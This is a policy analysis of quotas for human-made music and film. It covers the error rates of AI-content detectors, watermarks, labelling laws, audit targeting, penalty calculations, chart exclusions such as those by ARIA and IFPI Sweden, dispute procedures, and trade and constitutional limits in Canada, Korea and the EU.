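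Suppose a detector flags 95% of AI-generated works and 1% of human ones. If 44% of 100,000 works are AI-generated, as among Deezer's uploads in April 2026, the detector flags 41,800 of the 44,000 AI-generated works and 560 of the 56,000 human ones, so 98.7% of the works it flags are AI-generated.

Now suppose that producers have already signed statements that all 100,000 works are human-made, and that only 2% of the statements are lies or mistakes. The detector flags 1,900 of the 2,000 AI-generated works and 980 of the 98,000 human ones. Only 66% of the flags are right, and the rest put honest producers under suspicion. The detector's error rates are the same as before, but it now checks far more human works, so it wrongly flags more of them.

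The table shows the same calculation with published error rates. The third row shows the result if the detector's false positive rate rises on unfamiliar music while its catch rate stays the same.

| Detector | AI works caught / human works flagged | Human works flagged if 44% are AI | Flags that are right | Human works flagged if 2% are AI | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% / 1% | 560 | 98.7% | 980 | 66.0% |
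| Deezer's published method, familiar music | 97.2% / 2.0% | 1,120 | 97.4% | 1,960 | 49.8% |
| Deezer's published method, unfamiliar music | 97.2% / 5.6% | 3,136 | 93.2% | 5,488 | 26.2% |
| Ircam Amplify | 71.1% / 9.0% | 5,040 | 86.1% | 8,820 | 13.9% |
| Deezer's live system, by its own figures | 99.8% / 0.01% | 6 | over 99.9% | 10 | 99.5% |

By Deezer's own figures, a detector would be reliable enough for almost any purpose, but by the benchmark's figures for the published method, about half the flags among attested works would be wrong. A regulator would therefore have to measure the false positive rate itself, on the kind of music its producers submit. If a detector makes no mistakes on a set of human tracks, its true error rate on such tracks is probably below three divided by the number of tracks. Confirming a rate of one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 human tracks with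 no false flags. Liu and colleagues' ordinary test had about 2,000, and ResNet18+Spec made no errors on them.

The calculation probably overstates the share of falsely declared works a detector would catch, because people who sign false statements have a reason to submit works that are hardest to detect, such as edited files or songs made only partly with AI. If the example detector caught half of the 2,000 instead of 95%, only about 51% of its flags would be correct.

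Running two detectors would help a lot if their mistakes were unrelated. If each wrongly flagged 1% of human works, both would flag only about ten of the 98,000. But detectors that look for the same traces will tend to make the same mistakes, and running one detector on the same file again adds no new evidence.

### Works made partly with AI

In September 2026, KOMCA and five other Korean music bodies were close to choosing a supplier of detection software. Pyo notes that such tools reportedly still perform poorly when AI did only part of the work, and recent experiments support this.

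Rigaud and colleagues took a detector that was almost perfect on whole tracks and tested it on songs that mixed AI and real parts. It flagged 12% to 89% of songs with AI vocals over a real backing, depending on how loud the vocals were, and 97% to 100% of songs with real vocals over an AI backing. Backing tracks with drums probably dominate the high frequencies that the detector examines.

Under a quota that depended on who sang the lead vocal, the detector would wrongly flag nearly every song with a human singer and a generated band, and would miss many songs with a generated singer and a human band.

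Splitting a song into vocals and instruments and testing each part failed, because the splitting software spread traces of AI generation from one part into the other. When a real singer performed over an AI backing, the detector flagged the vocals as AI about 95% of the time. Rigaud and colleagues did better by leaving the song whole and estimating how loud each part was from moment to moment, so a second program could work out which part the traces came from. Telling a human singer with an AI backing apart from a fully generated song remained the hardest case.

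*A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection* (Namballa, Rigaud and Hennequin, 2026) extended the idea to individual instruments. The system worked well for vocals, drums and guitar and less well for piano. For bass it did no better than chance, so the researchers left bass out of the final version. The vocal result is encouraging for a rule about lead vocals, which the record industry's labels also use. But the researchers made their mixtures with a neural codec, and nobody yet knows how well the results carry over to songs people make with commercial services.

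A quota might instead depend on how much of a song AI made. *How Much AI Is in This Track* (2026) found that an ordinary detector's score rises with the AI share of the sound, but the score is noisy and poorly calibrated. A score of 60% therefore does not mean that AI made 60% of the song. Even a perfect measurement would only capture sound energy, and a generated drum loop can be louder than a human melody without being more important to the song.

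None of these methods applies when people perform a song that AI wrote, because the recording is made entirely by humans. Software can still test the lyrics as text.

The public seems to care about these differences. In Deezer and Ipsos's 2026 survey, 54% found it unacceptable for a favourite artist to make a full track with little human involvement, while 45% accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering (Wendel). A regulator cannot distinguish between these uses with a detector that only labels songs as AI or human.

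### What a missing watermark proves

A watermark avoids much of the guesswork because the generator's maker chooses the signal. In one common method for text, a secret key is used to mark half of the possible next words as favoured at each step, and the generator chooses from that half slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice the difference, but software with the key can detect it by counting the favoured words.

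Someone writing a 200-word passage without the generator would use about 100 favoured words by luck, and would reach 140 less than once in ten million tries. A short lyric provides much weaker evidence. Luck alone would produce the same proportion, 28 favoured words out of 40, roughly once in 100 tries, so a regulator that checked thousands of human-written lyrics would find many such coincidences.

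To watermark images, sound or video, the generator's maker hides a pattern in the pixels or the sound wave. Google does this for its own models with SynthID, which also watermarks text. A well-designed watermark produces far fewer false alarms than a detector, so finding one is good evidence that someone used a particular tool. It does not show how much of the work the tool made, since the mark could come from one generated instrument or one repaired scene.

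A missing watermark is weak evidence that a person made the work. The generator's maker may not have added one, and people can run openly available models on their own computers without it. The regulator may lack the key needed to detect the watermark, or editing and file conversion may have weakened the signal. A pianist who learns a generated melody and records it produces an unmarked file. Works from before watermarking are also unmarked, whoever made them.

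Watermarks would do little to help enforce a minimum share of human-made work, where producers must prove that people made their works. Under a cap on AI-generated work, a regulator could count watermarked works against a broadcaster, but the broadcaster could most easily avoid this by buying from suppliers whose tools leave no watermark.

### Labelling laws in the EU, China and Korea

Governments have begun to require marks on AI-generated media, which could give regulators more to detect. The main European rule, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, requires providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks on its output. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. People and companies that publish deepfakes, meaning generated or altered images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic, must disclose this to the public. For evidently artistic or fictional works, they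 can do so in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment.

These duties started to apply on 2 August 2026, as Daws (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*. Existing systems appear to have had longer to comply with the marking rule. The European Commission proposed a transition period for them in November 2025, and BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives 2 December 2026 as the start of the marking duty. The evidence for the December date is weaker, so a broadcaster relying on it should check the amended law.

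Punto Informatico's *AI Act* reports the publication of a voluntary code of practice meant to help companies comply. An early draft asked them to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, because no single technique was reliable enough. Marking text has proved contentious. Anthropic has set out how it will mark the output of its Claude models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts reject claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

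Article 50 would help a quota less than its wording suggests. A generated song by an invented singer may not count as a deepfake, since it need not resemble any real person or event. Listeners might then get no notice, although the file should still contain a mark. The law also does not require anyone to report how much of a work people made.

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, go further because they also bind the platforms that distribute content. AI services must add a visible or audible label in specified cases and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads and grade them by strength of evidence. They mark a work as AI-generated if the hidden label is present, as possibly generated if there is no hidden label but the uploader declares AI use, and as suspected if they find only other traces. A quota regulator could usefully copy this grading,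 because it separates works a detector has only flagged from works proven to be AI-generated.

Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses that offer generative AI to tell users about it and label the results, with more flexible notice for artistic works. The duty falls on the businesses that provide the AI, so a songwriter or film-maker who only uses a tool does not have to label the finished work. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The United States has no equivalent federal duty, though a Senate bill from June 2026 would require visible and machine-readable labels on generated audio, video and images (Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* (2026)).

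### Choosing whom to audit

A detector that is too unreliable to prove a case can still be very useful for choosing whom to investigate. Suppose again that 2,000 of the 100,000 attested works are AI-generated, and that the regulator can audit 2,000 works. If it picks them at random, it can expect about 40 to be AI-generated. If it picks at random from the works that the example detector flags, it can expect about 1,320. With the benchmark rates for Deezer's published method, where half the flags are wrong, it would still find about 1,000, and even with the higher false positive rate for unfamiliar music, it would find more than 500.

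Selecting works with Deezer's published method would also subject fewer producers of human-made works to an audit, about 1,000 compared with about 1,960 under random selection. But the same people might be chosen repeatedly, because whatever in their sound or equipment triggers the detector will probably still be there on their next record. A regulator could reduce these repeat audits by recording why an earlier audit cleared someone.

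The regulator should keep spending part of its audit budget on randomly chosen works. Otherwise people could submit works that the detector misses and never face questions. Random audits are also the regulator's only way to estimate how many such works there are.

The share of flags that are correct across a large group doesn't show how likely a flag on a single disputed song is to be correct, because nobody knows how likely the songwriter was to cheat before the software examined the file. Dugelay and colleagues warn that a false accusation can irreparably harm a musician's income and reputation. They advise using scores as supporting evidence, with a person reviewing each case.

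Some detectors produce evidence that people can dispute. Deezer's tool can identify which generator's traces it found, so the songwriter can respond to that specific claim, perhaps by naming a restoration program that leaves similar peaks and running it again in front of an expert. A neural network that outputs only "93% AI" gives the songwriter no specific claim to rebut. A regulator that expects disputes should therefore prefer a detector whose findings an expert can examine, even if another scores slightly better on a benchmark.

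## Enforcing the quota and handling disputes

An audit that exposes a false claim changes little unless someone loses money or status as a result. National quotas divide responsibility between the service and the producer. The service is responsible for meeting the quota, so a radio station that plays too few Canadian songs is in breach regardless of who made the records. The producer is responsible for whether a work qualifies, and can lose the work's certificate and any tax credit that came with it.

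### Who answers for a shortfall

In Korea, cinemas are responsible for meeting the quota, and the local government can order a cinema that misses its 73 days to suspend business. Suspension punishes the cinema but also stops it from showing Korean films. Anyone can easily find a shortfall by reading a cinema's listings. The movement to defend the quota had its own Screen Quota Monitoring Group, whose white paper and data book are among the archive documents described in Asia Business Daily's *211 Screen Quota Defense Materials Released by Video Archive*. Volunteers could not monitor a human-made quota in the same way, because listings don't show who wrote the script.

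France's media regulator, Arcom, normally responds to a broadcaster's first breach with only a formal notice to comply. If the broadcaster breaks the rule again, Arcom can fine it up to 3% of its annual turnover, or 5% for a further breach. Tying the cap to turnover keeps fines bearable for small stations but noticeable for large ones.

The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive binds governments, which must make services comply. If a government fails, the European Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, but the Commission cannot fine a broadcaster or a streaming service. It also relies largely on governments' reports, which they submit every two years. The regulator in a service's home country generally supervises it across the EU, so officials in another country may have to deal with a shortfall in the Hungarian catalogue, even though their own viewers are unaffected. This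 may partly explain why several national catalogues were still below 30% in 2025.

A human-made quota would make it harder to divide responsibility between service and producer. Suppose a station broadcasts 2,000 songs a week and must fill 60% of those plays, or 1,200, with human-made music. It counts 1,230 plays of songs with signed declarations. An audit later finds that two of the songs, which account for 50 of those plays, came from a music generator. The true count was 1,180, or 59%, so the station missed the quota and had no way of knowing.

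Canada's Online Streaming Act clarified that people accused of existing broadcasting offences can defend themselves by showing due diligence. A human-made quota could protect stations similarly by counting a song's plays toward the quota until an audit ends, unless the station had reason to doubt that the song was human-made. Complete immunity would go too far, because stations could then benefit from suppliers' false paperwork.

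### Canada's record with radio stations

Until 2025 the CRTC generally checked a radio station's record when its licence came up for renewal, which could be seven years after the last check. The CRTC's *Modernization of radio processes* (2025) lists nine measures it could take against a station that had broken the rules. They ranged from an on-air announcement of the breach to revoking the licence, and none was a fine. The closest was an order to pay extra into the development of Canadian music and talent. The CRTC most often chose a short renewal, so that the station's next review came sooner.

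Some stations seem to have accepted this. In 2020 the CRTC found the Montreal station CJWI non-compliant for the fourth licence term in a row and renewed its licence for two years, according to The Wire Report's *Montreal radio station non-compliant for fourth straight licence term* (2020). Some of the breaches may not have concerned music.

Another case involved only a language quota. French-language songs made up 60% of the popular vocal music that the Quebec broadcaster Radio Ville-Marie played between 3 and 9 October 2021, below its 65% minimum. The broadcaster blamed the pandemic, which had halted its regular production of live French-language concerts, and said it planned to add more than five hours a week of programmes with French-language Canadian music. The CRTC (2023) still found it non-compliant, but the decision came more than a year after the week in question.

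CKUA, a listener-funded broadcaster in Alberta, missed by far more. The Western Standard reports that Canadian songs made up as little as 3% of its music in some weeks, against a minimum of 35%. CKUA partly blamed its annual fundraising campaign, saying that donations provide 70% of its operating revenue. The article also says that a former CRTC chair, Konrad von Finckenstein, told senators in 2014 that no regulator would ever revoke a public broadcaster's licence for breaching its requirements. The harshest penalty will deter few stations if nobody expects the regulator to use it.

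In October 2025 the CRTC stopped using short licence renewals after concluding that they had not reduced breaches. It had been processing more than 300 renewals a year, although the vast majority of stations complied fully at all times. New licences now have no end date. Instead, the CRTC will audit stations at random and in response to complaints, and it can impose new conditions on a station at any time. The Western Standard reported that in 2026 the CRTC proposed removing the end dates from almost all existing licences too.

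Enforcement under the new system starts gently and becomes stricter, with tools that include on-air announcements and administrative monetary penalties, according to Fasken (2025). These penalties, introduced by the Online Streaming Act in 2023, are fines that do not require a criminal prosecution. Breaking a CRTC regulation or order made under the main part of the Broadcasting Act is enough to incur one, according to the text published by the Department of Justice Canada. The maximum for a company is C$10 million for a first violation and C$15 million for later ones, far more than a local station could plausibly gain by missing a music quota.

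During the consultation, Rogers asked the CRTC to treat honest mistakes differently from deliberate breaches. The Forum for Research and Policy in Communications wanted penalties to be the only tool. It also pointed out that the CRTC has no public database of compliance, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge which measures work. Two small broadcasters, Stillwater and a Manitoba company, proposed automated weekly monitoring of Canadian content. This is realistic because software can match each song against a list of Canadian ones, but the same method would work for human-made songs only if someone had already certified them.

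The CRTC has so far had less success against foreign streaming services. It ordered them to contribute 5% of their Canadian revenue to Canadian programming and music funds, but the Federal Court of Appeal suspended payments while it considered the services' challenges. The suspension was still in force in early 2026, according to Fasken's review of the year. Legislators should expect the largest services to go to court before they pay anything.

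### When cheating pays

A false claim is a bad bet if the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

audit probability × chance that an audit exposes the claim × penalty > gain

Suppose a producer gains 50,000 by passing off a generated work as human-made, and the regulator audits one work in twenty. If audits expose 90% of false claims, the chance of exposure is 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%. For the expected penalty to outweigh the gain, the penalty must exceed 50,000 ÷ 0.045, or about 1.1 million. If audits expose only 40%, the chance falls to 2% and the penalty must exceed 2.5 million. The table gives the penalty needed in these and other cases.

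| Works audited | Audits expose 90% | Audits expose 40% | Audits expose 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in twenty | 1.1 million | 2.5 million | 10 million |
| One in five | 278,000 | 625,000 | 2.5 million |
| One in two | 111,000 | 250,000 | 1 million |

The 90% column is plausible for a claim about who worked on a film, because payroll and tax records exist. A claim that a songwriter working alone wrote a lyric probably belongs in a column further to the right.

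By this standard, the penalties KOMCA planned in 2026 were too low. It could have reclaimed the royalties and charged up to three times that amount on top, so someone who made a false claim stood to lose at most four times what they gained. That would have deterred false claims only if KOMCA exposed more than a quarter of them. If its checks exposed 40% of the false claims they examined, it would have had to check over 62% of songs.

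When the CRTC, Canada's broadcasting regulator, monitored a week of a radio station's broadcasts, it would almost certainly notice if the station had missed its quota. But it usually monitored stations only when their licences were up for renewal, and it usually renewed the licences of those that had fallen short, so stations could expect almost no penalty.

Very large penalties also fail when the cheat cannot pay them. If a musician has savings of 100,000, a fine of 2.5 million is in practice a fine of 100,000. That would outweigh a gain of 50,000 only if the chance of exposure were above 50%. If audits expose only 40% of false claims, even auditing every song would not be enough.

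More precise targeting lowers the penalty needed. In the earlier example, where a detector picks which declared works to audit, about two thirds of false claims would face an audit. If audits expose 40% of those, a penalty of about 190,000 is enough. But works that the detector misses face only random audits, so the penalty needed for them is again in the millions.

A regulator that exposes one false claim can also act against the supplier's other works. Suppose a company has made 20 false claims worth 50,000 each. If the regulator audits one work in twenty and detects 90% of the false claims it audits, there is about a 60% chance that it exposes at least one. If the company forfeits only the gain from the works the regulator catches, its expected loss is 45,000. If one exposed claim makes it forfeit the gain from all 20 works, unless it can prove the other claims, its expected loss is about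 600,000. ARIA has a version of this sanction for the Australian music charts. Its code lets it suspend a record supplier's requests to have its titles counted until the supplier reports on how it has fixed the problem, and exclude serious or repeat offenders altogether.

The formula assumes that cheats calculate and care only about money, which is unfair to most musicians but about right for someone uploading thousands of generated tracks under invented names. Even so, it suggests that regulators can't make up for weak evidence with severe fines. A quota that depends on whether a named singer recorded the vocal needs a much smaller penalty than one that depends on who thought of the words, because the recording is easier to prove.

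### Songs that charts have removed

Official music charts have begun to exclude AI-generated songs though no law requires it, which gives some idea of how enforcement might work. The best-known case is a version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" by the Queensland DJ Josh Fawaz, which became the most-played song on Australian radio (The Express Tribune, 2026). *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that the song had spent 16 weeks in the Australian top 20 by 25 August 2026.

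Other producers accused Fawaz of using generative AI without disclosing it. In June he replied on Instagram that he had used it "as a tool" and that it was "not that deep". The song's credits later changed to acknowledge AI for the vocals and drums. On 28 August, three days after ARIA announced its new rule, the song disappeared from the Australian Artist Singles chart, according to The Music Network. The new criteria apply only to charts dated from 31 August, so they do not affect the song's earlier chart positions.

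The decision was easy because an AI lead vocal is enough to exclude a recording, and the credits listed one. ARIA's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, expects borderline cases to be harder. She told a conference in Brisbane that decisions would be "a bit of a case-by-case" and would not be perfect (Griffiths, 2026, *I'm Not About Promoting That Music*).

Record suppliers must declare any use of generative AI when they submit a release to ARIA, which investigates if someone raises a credible concern. ARIA's published guidance does not mention detection software. ARIA can exclude a title if the supplier doesn't help to check it. It can also correct past charts, withdraw gold and platinum certifications, and ask for the return of a number-one award (ARIA, 2026). These sanctions may hurt an established artist more than a modest fine would.

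ARIA's rule is not yet clear enough for suppliers. McGuirk quotes an ARIA statement that humans must have written the song and performed the lead vocal and main instruments, but the definition of an eligible track on ARIA's website does not mention writing. McGuirk also reports that eligible music must come from legal AI services, but ARIA says that for now it is not checking whether services are authorised. A regulator that published two conflicting versions of a rule would probably lose its first appeal.

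In January, IFPI Sweden barred Jacub's "Jag vet, du är inte min" from the country's official charts after the journalist Emanuel Karlsten had traced its makers. The song had reached number one on Spotify's Swedish chart. Music Business Worldwide's *AI-created track blocked from Sweden’s Official Charts* reports that Karlsten looked up the song's registration with STIM, the Swedish songwriters' society. The registration listed five authors, four of them connected to the Danish music publisher Stellar. Stellar's website named two of the four as responsible for an AI department that handled visuals.

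Karlsten learned from the registration who was behind the song, but not how they had made it. Stellar defended the process as human-driven and denied that its prompts had referred to the Swedish singer Albin Lee Meldau. It is unclear what evidence IFPI Sweden had about the recording itself, or whether Stellar had any formal way to appeal. A public register of authors would also help a quota regulator, because journalists and rivals could do some of the checking for free.

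In November 2025, before the charts had a common rule, the British act HAVEN. reached the Australian top ten with "I Run". The song then disappeared from most streaming services amid allegations of AI use, according to The Music's *HAVEN.'s Viral Hit 'I Run' Removed From Streaming Platforms Amid AI Speculation*. A written chart rule at least gives an artist a stated standard to dispute.

More national decisions are likely. IFPI is working to extend its principles to other charts, including those of France, Germany and Korea but not those of Britain or the United States. Korea's Circle Chart will be an awkward test of the principles if it adopts them, because MEOMURU reached number one on Melon in November.

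These cases make enforcement look easier than it would be under a quota, because rivals and journalists already watch hit songs closely. Most works that fill a quota would never attract a complaint. Exclusion from a chart also doesn't stop anyone from hearing the song. ARIA says its rule does not affect royalties or radio play, and Herd has had to ask radio stations to change their own codes. A quota gives stations a reason to play the songs that count toward it, so a mistaken exclusion would harm the artist more than exclusion from a chart does.

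### When the accusation is wrong

ARIA has the most detailed published procedure for an artist who disputes an accusation. It works like this:

1. ARIA tells the artist's side what the concern is and invites evidence before it decides.
2. If they disagree with the decision, an ARIA executive from outside the charts department circulates both positions and a recommendation. If asked, the record supplier must explain how it made the recording.
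3. ARIA's Chart & Marketing Committee, made up of senior executives from member companies, normally has at most 48 hours to respond. A member who does not reply counts as agreeing with the recommendation.
4. The ARIA Board makes the final decision by majority vote.

Committee members cannot vote on a dispute that involves their company, and Board members cannot vote if their company has a link to the song. Competitors can vote, although removing a hit may move their own songs up the chart. ARIA points out that its Board includes representatives of independent labels and artists. A public regulator would still need to offer an appeal to someone with no stake in the outcome. Canadian producers, for example, can challenge a decision on a film certificate in the Federal Court.

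ARIA announced that artists and their representatives could contest an exclusion, but the code covers disputes only with record suppliers and companies that provide sales data. An artist whose label has lost interest may have no one to bring the case. ARIA need not recalculate a chart unless someone reports the error by midday on the day after publication, so an artist who wins an appeal a month later may never recover the lost chart positions.

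Disputes are confidential, and ARIA does not publish a list of excluded recordings. This protects musicians who are wrongly accused, but it also prevents others from learning what is allowed. A regulator could publish the reasons for its decisions without the names.

The code's most useful feature for a quota is that it sets two standards of proof. ARIA can keep a title off the chart if it "reasonably considers" that the title undermines the chart's integrity, which includes titles that humans did not substantially create. To find that a company has breached the code, it must conclude that a breach is more likely than not. A quota law could separate the two decisions further. Producers would have to prove that a work is human-made for it to count, but the regulator would have to prove that a declaration was false before imposing a penalty. A songwriter who lost the evidence in a laptop failure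 could then lose the work's human-made status without being found to have lied.

High penalties make this separation more important. Suppose the regulator audits 2,000 works that a detector flagged, and 680 of them are human-made, as in the earlier example. If auditors wrongly conclude that one in twenty of those 680 is AI-generated, 34 honest producers face the penalty. If they also catch 40% of the 1,320 false claims, they penalise 528 cheats, so about 6% of the people penalised are innocent. That error rate would be hard to defend when each penalty is 2.5 million. The regulator could reserve the largest penalties for cases with evidence from outside the work, such as a payment to a ghostwriter or a message admitting the use of a generator.

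The evidence a person can offer depends on the accusation. A singer can perform the song again and a band can call its engineer as a witness, but no lyricist can prove they never consulted a chatbot. An accused person therefore needs to know exactly what the regulator suspects and why.

Time limits should protect both sides. KOMCA's short-lived rules gave songwriters 30 days to respond, which is realistic for someone who has kept session files. The law should also stop the regulator from reopening a work once its producer is no longer required to keep records. Otherwise a musician could lose a case about a ten-year-old song because the drafts no longer exist.

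Stations and streaming services could do the most damage before a dispute is decided. If a disputed song might later stop counting toward their quota, they have reason to drop it as soon as it is challenged, and a rival could then get a song off the radio by filing a complaint. Counting the song until the regulator decides removes most of the incentive to drop it. The regulator could also require complainants to sign their allegations and give reasons, and penalize those who knowingly make false ones.

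## Staying within trade and constitutional law

A well-drafted quota can still fail if another government or a court objects to it. Trade law has special rules for quotas, most of which governments wrote so they could keep favouring national work. A quota for human-made work would instead favour a method of production, so it fits those rules awkwardly.

### The rules for cinema, television and streaming

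The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty on trade in goods, normally stops a government from reserving a share of its market for domestic products. Article IV makes an exception for cinema, where Britain and others already had quotas. A government may reserve a minimum share of screen time for films of national origin if it counts the share cinema by cinema over at least a year. It may not divide the remaining time among foreign countries, with a narrow exception for quotas that existed in 1947. The article permits only screen quotas, so Britain's 1948 Act dropped its separate quota on distributors, which had led to the quota quickies. Screen quotas also remain open to negotiation under Article IV.

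When the European Community adopted television quotas in 1989, the United States argued that programmes were goods and that the quotas broke GATT. The Community replied that broadcasting was a service. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), in force since 1995, lets each government decide how far to open its service sectors. A member has to admit foreign suppliers and treat them like its own only in the sectors it lists, and the EU and Canada did not list audiovisual services.

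GATS also requires members to treat all foreign countries alike, unless they registered an exemption. The EU needed one because its definition of European works favours some non-EU countries over others. Exemptions were meant to last ten years, but the EU still relies on its own.

New Zealand included audiovisual services in its trade commitments. This was an obstacle when a later government considered compulsory quotas for local music on radio, and in 2002 the government agreed to a voluntary code with broadcasters instead. That code probably explains why researchers disagree about whether New Zealand has a quota.

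### How Korea traded away half its quota

Korea's screen quota was a type that Article IV allows, so the United States opposed it through negotiation. Talks on an investment treaty stalled in the late 1990s, largely over the quota. In January 2006 the Korean government announced that it would halve the quota to 73 days, which Washington had treated as one of several preconditions for free-trade talks. The two governments announced those talks about a week later.

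The trade agreement made it very hard for Korea to reverse its quota cut from 146 days to 73. The agreement, in force since March 2012, lists the 73-day quota among the restrictions that Korea may keep but not tighten. If Korea loosened the quota further, the looser version would become the new limit. A government that wanted to return to 146 days would have to renegotiate or break the agreement.

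Korea reserved the right to set the criteria for deciding whether a broadcast or audiovisual programme is Korean. Its government could plausibly use this right to stop counting AI-generated programmes toward its broadcasting quotas, though it is less clear that the reservation covers films in cinemas.

### Canada's exemption and American tariffs

On paper, Canada's cultural policies are unusually well protected. Article 32.6 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) exempts Canadian measures on cultural industries, including film, music and broadcasting, from almost all of the agreement. But if a measure would otherwise break the agreement's rules, the other parties may retaliate with one "of equivalent commercial effect". The United States can also raise tariffs under its own statutes.

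On 21 May 2026 the CRTC ordered large streaming services to put 15% of their Canadian revenue into Canadian content, up from 5%. On 3 June the government told the CRTC to change course and promised $600 million of public money instead. *Ottawa tells CRTC to change course on increasing streamers' financial contributions* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the American studios' association and the US ambassador had both objected. *Starting Over* (Geist, 2026), by a law professor who has long criticised the Online Streaming Act, reports that in July a government lawyer told the Federal Court of Appeal that Ottawa intended to remove the 5% requirement too. That may leave the court, which had already suspended those payments, with nothing to decide.

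Trade talks collapsed on 21 August despite these concessions, and American tariffs of 50% on a range of Canadian goods took effect the next day. According to Percival (2026), in *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks*, the stated reasons included Canadian restrictions on alcohol, dairy products and vehicles. The tariffs have no general exemption for goods that meet the USMCA's requirements.

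The two governments disagree about the part culture played in the breakdown of their talks in August. Canada's chief negotiator, Janice Charette, told the CBC that in the final session the Americans were still asking Canada to remove its prominence rules for streaming services. Appleton (2026), in *They Already Had Almost Everything*, quotes her and accepts that goods were the larger part of the talks. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, maintains that the American objection was to the payments. Appleton answers that Canada had settled the payments question in June, so that question cannot have ended the talks.

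That is less decisive than it sounds, because Canada had announced a concession without completing it. By 10 November the government had not issued the promised policy direction to the CRTC, according to Geist's *Back-of-the-Napkin Cultural Policy* (2026). That week the culture minister, Marc Miller, was still promising "strict minimums" for what streaming services must invest in Canadian content themselves, The Canadian Press reported in *Federal government won’t clarify stance on possibility of future streamer payments* (2026). American negotiators could reasonably have considered the matter open.

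Still, the Canadian government conceded more readily on money than on visibility. *Culture Off the Table?* (Geist, 2026) argues that the government now sees its power to regulate how services distribute and promote culture as the one to defend. A quota falls under that power. Five days after the talks failed, the CRTC confirmed that it would go ahead with its prominence rules (The Canadian Press, *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes*, 2026). The next day the trade minister, Dominic LeBlanc, said that the United States had confirmed it would not take trade action against Canada's protections of language and culture (The Canadian Press, *U.S. confirms language, culture protections won’t be subject to trade actions*, 2026). The assurance rests on his account, and it has not ended the lobbying. In November an American technology group asked the White House to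 press Canada to scrap the Online Streaming Act (Collins, *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators*, 2026).

As of 2 December there was no deal. Percival reports that Canadian officials hoped for a preliminary deal around the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, before a threatened doubling of car tariffs on 1 January. The USMCA is also less secure because Washington declined in July to renew it. It will expire in 2036 unless all three countries extend it.

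Canada also has a constitutional dispute over Bill 109, Quebec's law on French-language content on streaming services. Geist (2026), in *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S*, argues that the law encroaches on federal power over broadcasting and expects the federal government to support a challenge. A provincial quota for human-made media on streaming services would face the same objection.

### European court rulings

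The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on national preferences in film more than once, and the reason a government gives has mattered a great deal. Spain once granted licences to dub foreign films only to distributors that agreed to distribute Spanish ones. In *Fedicine* (1993), the Court held that this broke the rules on free movement of services. Because the scheme helped Spanish producers whatever the content or quality of their films, the Court concluded that its aim was economic, which could not justify the discrimination.

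Spain successfully defended a rule based on language. It required television broadcasters to spend 5% of their operating revenue on European films and television films, and to reserve 60% of that money for works in one of Spain's official languages. The broadcasters' association, UTECA, challenged the law. In March 2009 the Court accepted that the rule restricted several of the freedoms in the EU treaties, but found that defending and promoting the country's languages justified the restriction. The language share came to 3% of revenue, which the Court did not consider excessive. Most of the beneficiaries would be Spanish producers, but the Court treated this as an ordinary consequence of a language rule. It also held that the funding was not state aid.

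The Belgian Constitutional Court cited that ruling on 26 March 2026, when it rejected most of Netflix's case against French-speaking Belgium. A 2023 decree there raised the maximum contribution to audiovisual production from 2.2% of turnover to 9.5%. The 9.5% rate will apply from 2027 to services with a turnover of at least €150 million. For a foreign service like Netflix, only revenue from the French-speaking Belgian market counts. A service that contributes by investing must put at least 35% of its minimum contribution into French-speaking Belgian works.

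In *Netflix's challenge to the new system of contributions to audiovisual production*, Hermanns (2026) reports that the court calculated the local share at 3.3% of turnover and the share for European works at 6.2%. The court held that neither was disproportionate to the aim of promoting cultural and linguistic diversity. It also rejected the claim of state aid.

Netflix's case is not over, because the Belgian court sent five questions to the EU's Court of Justice before ruling on the rest. Two concern how far a service can count buying rights to existing European works as investment. The answer could matter for a human-made rule, because buying the rights to old films is the cheapest way to support human work without employing anyone. Another concerns whether a country must consider what a service already pays elsewhere. Netflix agreed that the EU court was best placed to decide, according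 to The Brussels Times' *Netflix loses legal battle against Belgium's French-speaking community* (2026).

The Belgian case also depended on Article 13(2) of the EU's audiovisual directive, which lets a country require financial contributions, such as levies, from a service established elsewhere in the EU if it targets that country's audience. The directive has no matching provision for catalogue quotas, which the service's home country sets. France could therefore impose a stricter human-made quota on French services, but probably not on Netflix, whose European base is in the Netherlands. An EU-wide quota would avoid this problem.

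The audiovisual directive does not cover music streaming, so a national quota on streaming services would face limits under the e-Commerce Directive. In a 2023 case brought by Google, the Court of Justice held that a member state cannot impose general rules on a whole category of online services based in other member states. The e-Commerce Directive allows measures that promote cultural and linguistic diversity, but a government would have to persuade the Court that a preference for human authorship is such a measure.

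### Trade law and a quota without nationality

A quota open to human-made work from any country would not openly discriminate by national origin. A French quota, for example, would count a film made by people in Los Angeles but not one a Paris company generated with AI. American studios employ so many people that they might fill the quota more easily than a small French company relying on AI, which would weaken the usual complaint that a government is protecting its own producers. The arguments that follow are untested, since they extend treaty texts and older disputes to a kind of quota those treaties did not anticipate.

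A complainant could challenge a quota for its effects even if its rules didn't mention nationality. In the 1990s Canada taxed advertising in "split-run" magazines, which combined a foreign edition's articles with advertisements sold in Canada. The tax depended on the type of magazine, not the publisher's nationality, but in 1997 the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Appellate Body found that it protected Canadian magazines. A quota for human-made programmes could look similar if a country's own broadcasters used mostly human-made programmes and most AI-generated ones came from American or Chinese suppliers, especially if ministers had spoken about stopping foreign AI.

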